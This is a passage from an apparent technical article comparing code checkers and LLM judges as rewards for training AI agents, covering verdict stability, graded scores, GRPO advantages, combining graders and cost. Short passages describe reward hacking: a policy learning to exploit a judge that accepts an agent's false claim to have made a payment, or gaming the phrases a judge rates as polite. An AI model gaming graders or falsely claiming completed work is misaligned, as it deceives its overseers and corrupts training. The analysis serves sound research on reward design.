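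The combined method also handles broken environments less well than its four verdicts suggest, because the published formula gives an environment error a reward of 0, the same as a failure by the agent. A judge can help if it detects that the agent finished the work despite a fault, but not if the environment makes the task impossible. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 services, and one classified 11.5% of tasks as blocked while the other classified 14.0%.

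### How steady the verdicts are

A program that inspects a fixed state should return the same verdict every time, but a judge may not. Wang and colleagues had three models use the combined method to judge 100 recorded attempts five times each, and counted each verdict as completed or not.

| Judge | Pairs of verdicts that agreed | Fleiss' κ | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5% | 0.891 | 9.2% |
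| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8% | 0.826 | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.1% | 0.728 | 23.7% |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The flip rate seems to be the share of attempts on which the five verdicts weren't unanimous, since that reading fits the other columns. GPT-5, which supplied the training rewards, isn't among the three models.

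A learned judge's verdicts probably waver mostly on borderline attempts, where a reward of 0 or 1 is debatable anyway. These flips act like random errors, which slow training but seldom misdirect it. A judge can also be consistently wrong, however. If it always accepts an agent's false claim to have made a payment, a policy can learn to exploit that error.

### Using a judge's uncertainty

A judge can give a graded score instead of a yes or no. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model score an attempt from 1 to 20 and read the probability it assigns to every possible score. The reward is the average of the scores, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 10, and another a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 18. An ordinary judge would report the more likely score, 15, for both. The weighted averages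 are 13 and 16.2, so the second attempt ranks higher.

The researchers tested the method on pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, one successful and one failed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Using the full range of scores instead of a single level raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repeated judgements raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%, and combining three criteria, each of which reached 75% to 76% alone, raised it to 78.3%. Even in the best result, the judge ranked more than a fifth of the pairs wrongly. If the scores of good and bad attempts followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible pass mark would give a J of only about 0.4.

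Using the method as the reward when training Qwen3-8B on MATH with GRPO made learning about 1.1 times as sample-efficient, and in a robotics experiment the figure was about 1.8 times. Kwok and colleagues present these results as evidence that graded scores are useful rewards. There is good reason to expect some benefit, because pass-or-fail rewards give no signal when every rollout in a group fails, while graded scores nearly always differ between rollouts.

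The same property can cause harm. Suppose all 8 rollouts are wrong, and the judge scores seven of them 0.10 and the other 0.12 because it is neatly laid out. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the neat rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, as large as if it had been the only correct answer. A faint preference in the judge can therefore produce a full-sized update. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its update would be about as small as the preference.

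### Combining the two

Whether using a checker and a judge together helps depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. Suppose the checker accepts 70% of correct rollouts and 5% of wrong ones, while the judge accepts 85% of correct rollouts and 20% of wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.65. If their errors are independent, the combinations give these results on a task that the policy solves 2% of the time.

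| Reward if | TPR | False positive rate | J | Share of rewards that go to correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 22% |
| The judge accepts | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 8% |
| Either accepts | 0.955 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 8% |
| Both accept | 0.595 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 55% |

Accepting a rollout when either grader accepts it gives the highest J, but on a hard task most of the rewards then go to incorrect rollouts. Requiring both graders to accept gives the lowest J but the smallest share of rewards going to incorrect rollouts. The first rule suits tasks that the policy often solves and checkers that are too strict. The second suits hard tasks, unless the checker rejects every solution, in which case no rollout is rewarded whatever the judge decides.

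A checker's errors and a judge's errors won't be fully independent, especially when the same model writes the checker and acts as judge. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 wrote the tasks, the environments and the checking code, and then judged the results. If it misread a task when it wrote the code, it may well misread it again when it judges. A second grader from another developer would probably catch more errors, as the auditor built on a different model did in the Gym-Anything experiments.

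### Cost, repair and the kinds of task

Judges are now cheap enough that cost rarely decides the choice between a judge and a checker. Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 per training step for up to 1,024 verdicts from GPT-5, or about 0.18 cents per rollout at the full 1,024. At that price, judging the more than five million rollouts of R1-Zero's training would cost a little over $9,000. A checker costs almost nothing to run once it is written. In D3-Gym, planning and writing the scripts cost about 27 cents per task, not counting the test of their quality, so a script at that price would pay for itself after about 150 rollouts. Paying people to test and repair the checkers costs far more than either the judge or the scripts.

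Checkers are easier to repair than judges. A developer can read the condition that rejected a good solution, correct it, and rerun the checker on stored states to see which verdicts change. Most of OpenComputer's repairs took a single round. A judge's stated reason may not be the real cause of its verdict, and a new prompt that fixes one case can change the verdicts on others, so the developer has to retest it on the whole collection. Meyer and colleagues' judge improved greatly after they gave it explicit checks, which suggests that a developer can make a judge work somewhat more like a checker.

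Code has the clearest advantage over a learned judge when the outcome is a number, a file or a database entry and the task allows few correct end states, as in numerical mathematics and many spreadsheet and account-management tasks. The advantage holds only if the checker can access the relevant state and someone has tested it on correct solutions. In VerifierBench, checkers for tasks in simulated environments that had not been tested this way had an average true positive rate below 30%, so a judge may be the better reward for such tasks until a tested checker is available.

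Learned judges do better than model-written checkers when a correct result can take many forms. Rule-based matchers reject many correct answers to general science questions, probably because the same explanation can be phrased in different ways. Speech, diagrams and page layouts raise the same difficulty. A judge is also the only practical way to grade the quality of an essay, though it is hard to tell when the judge is wrong.

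Many instructions combine requirements that code can check with requirements that need judgment. If a user asks for a polite refusal in at most 100 words, a few lines of code can count the words and a judge can assess the politeness. With this split, the policy can't earn reward by getting the judge to accept a 130-word reply as short enough, although it can still learn which phrases the judge scores as polite.
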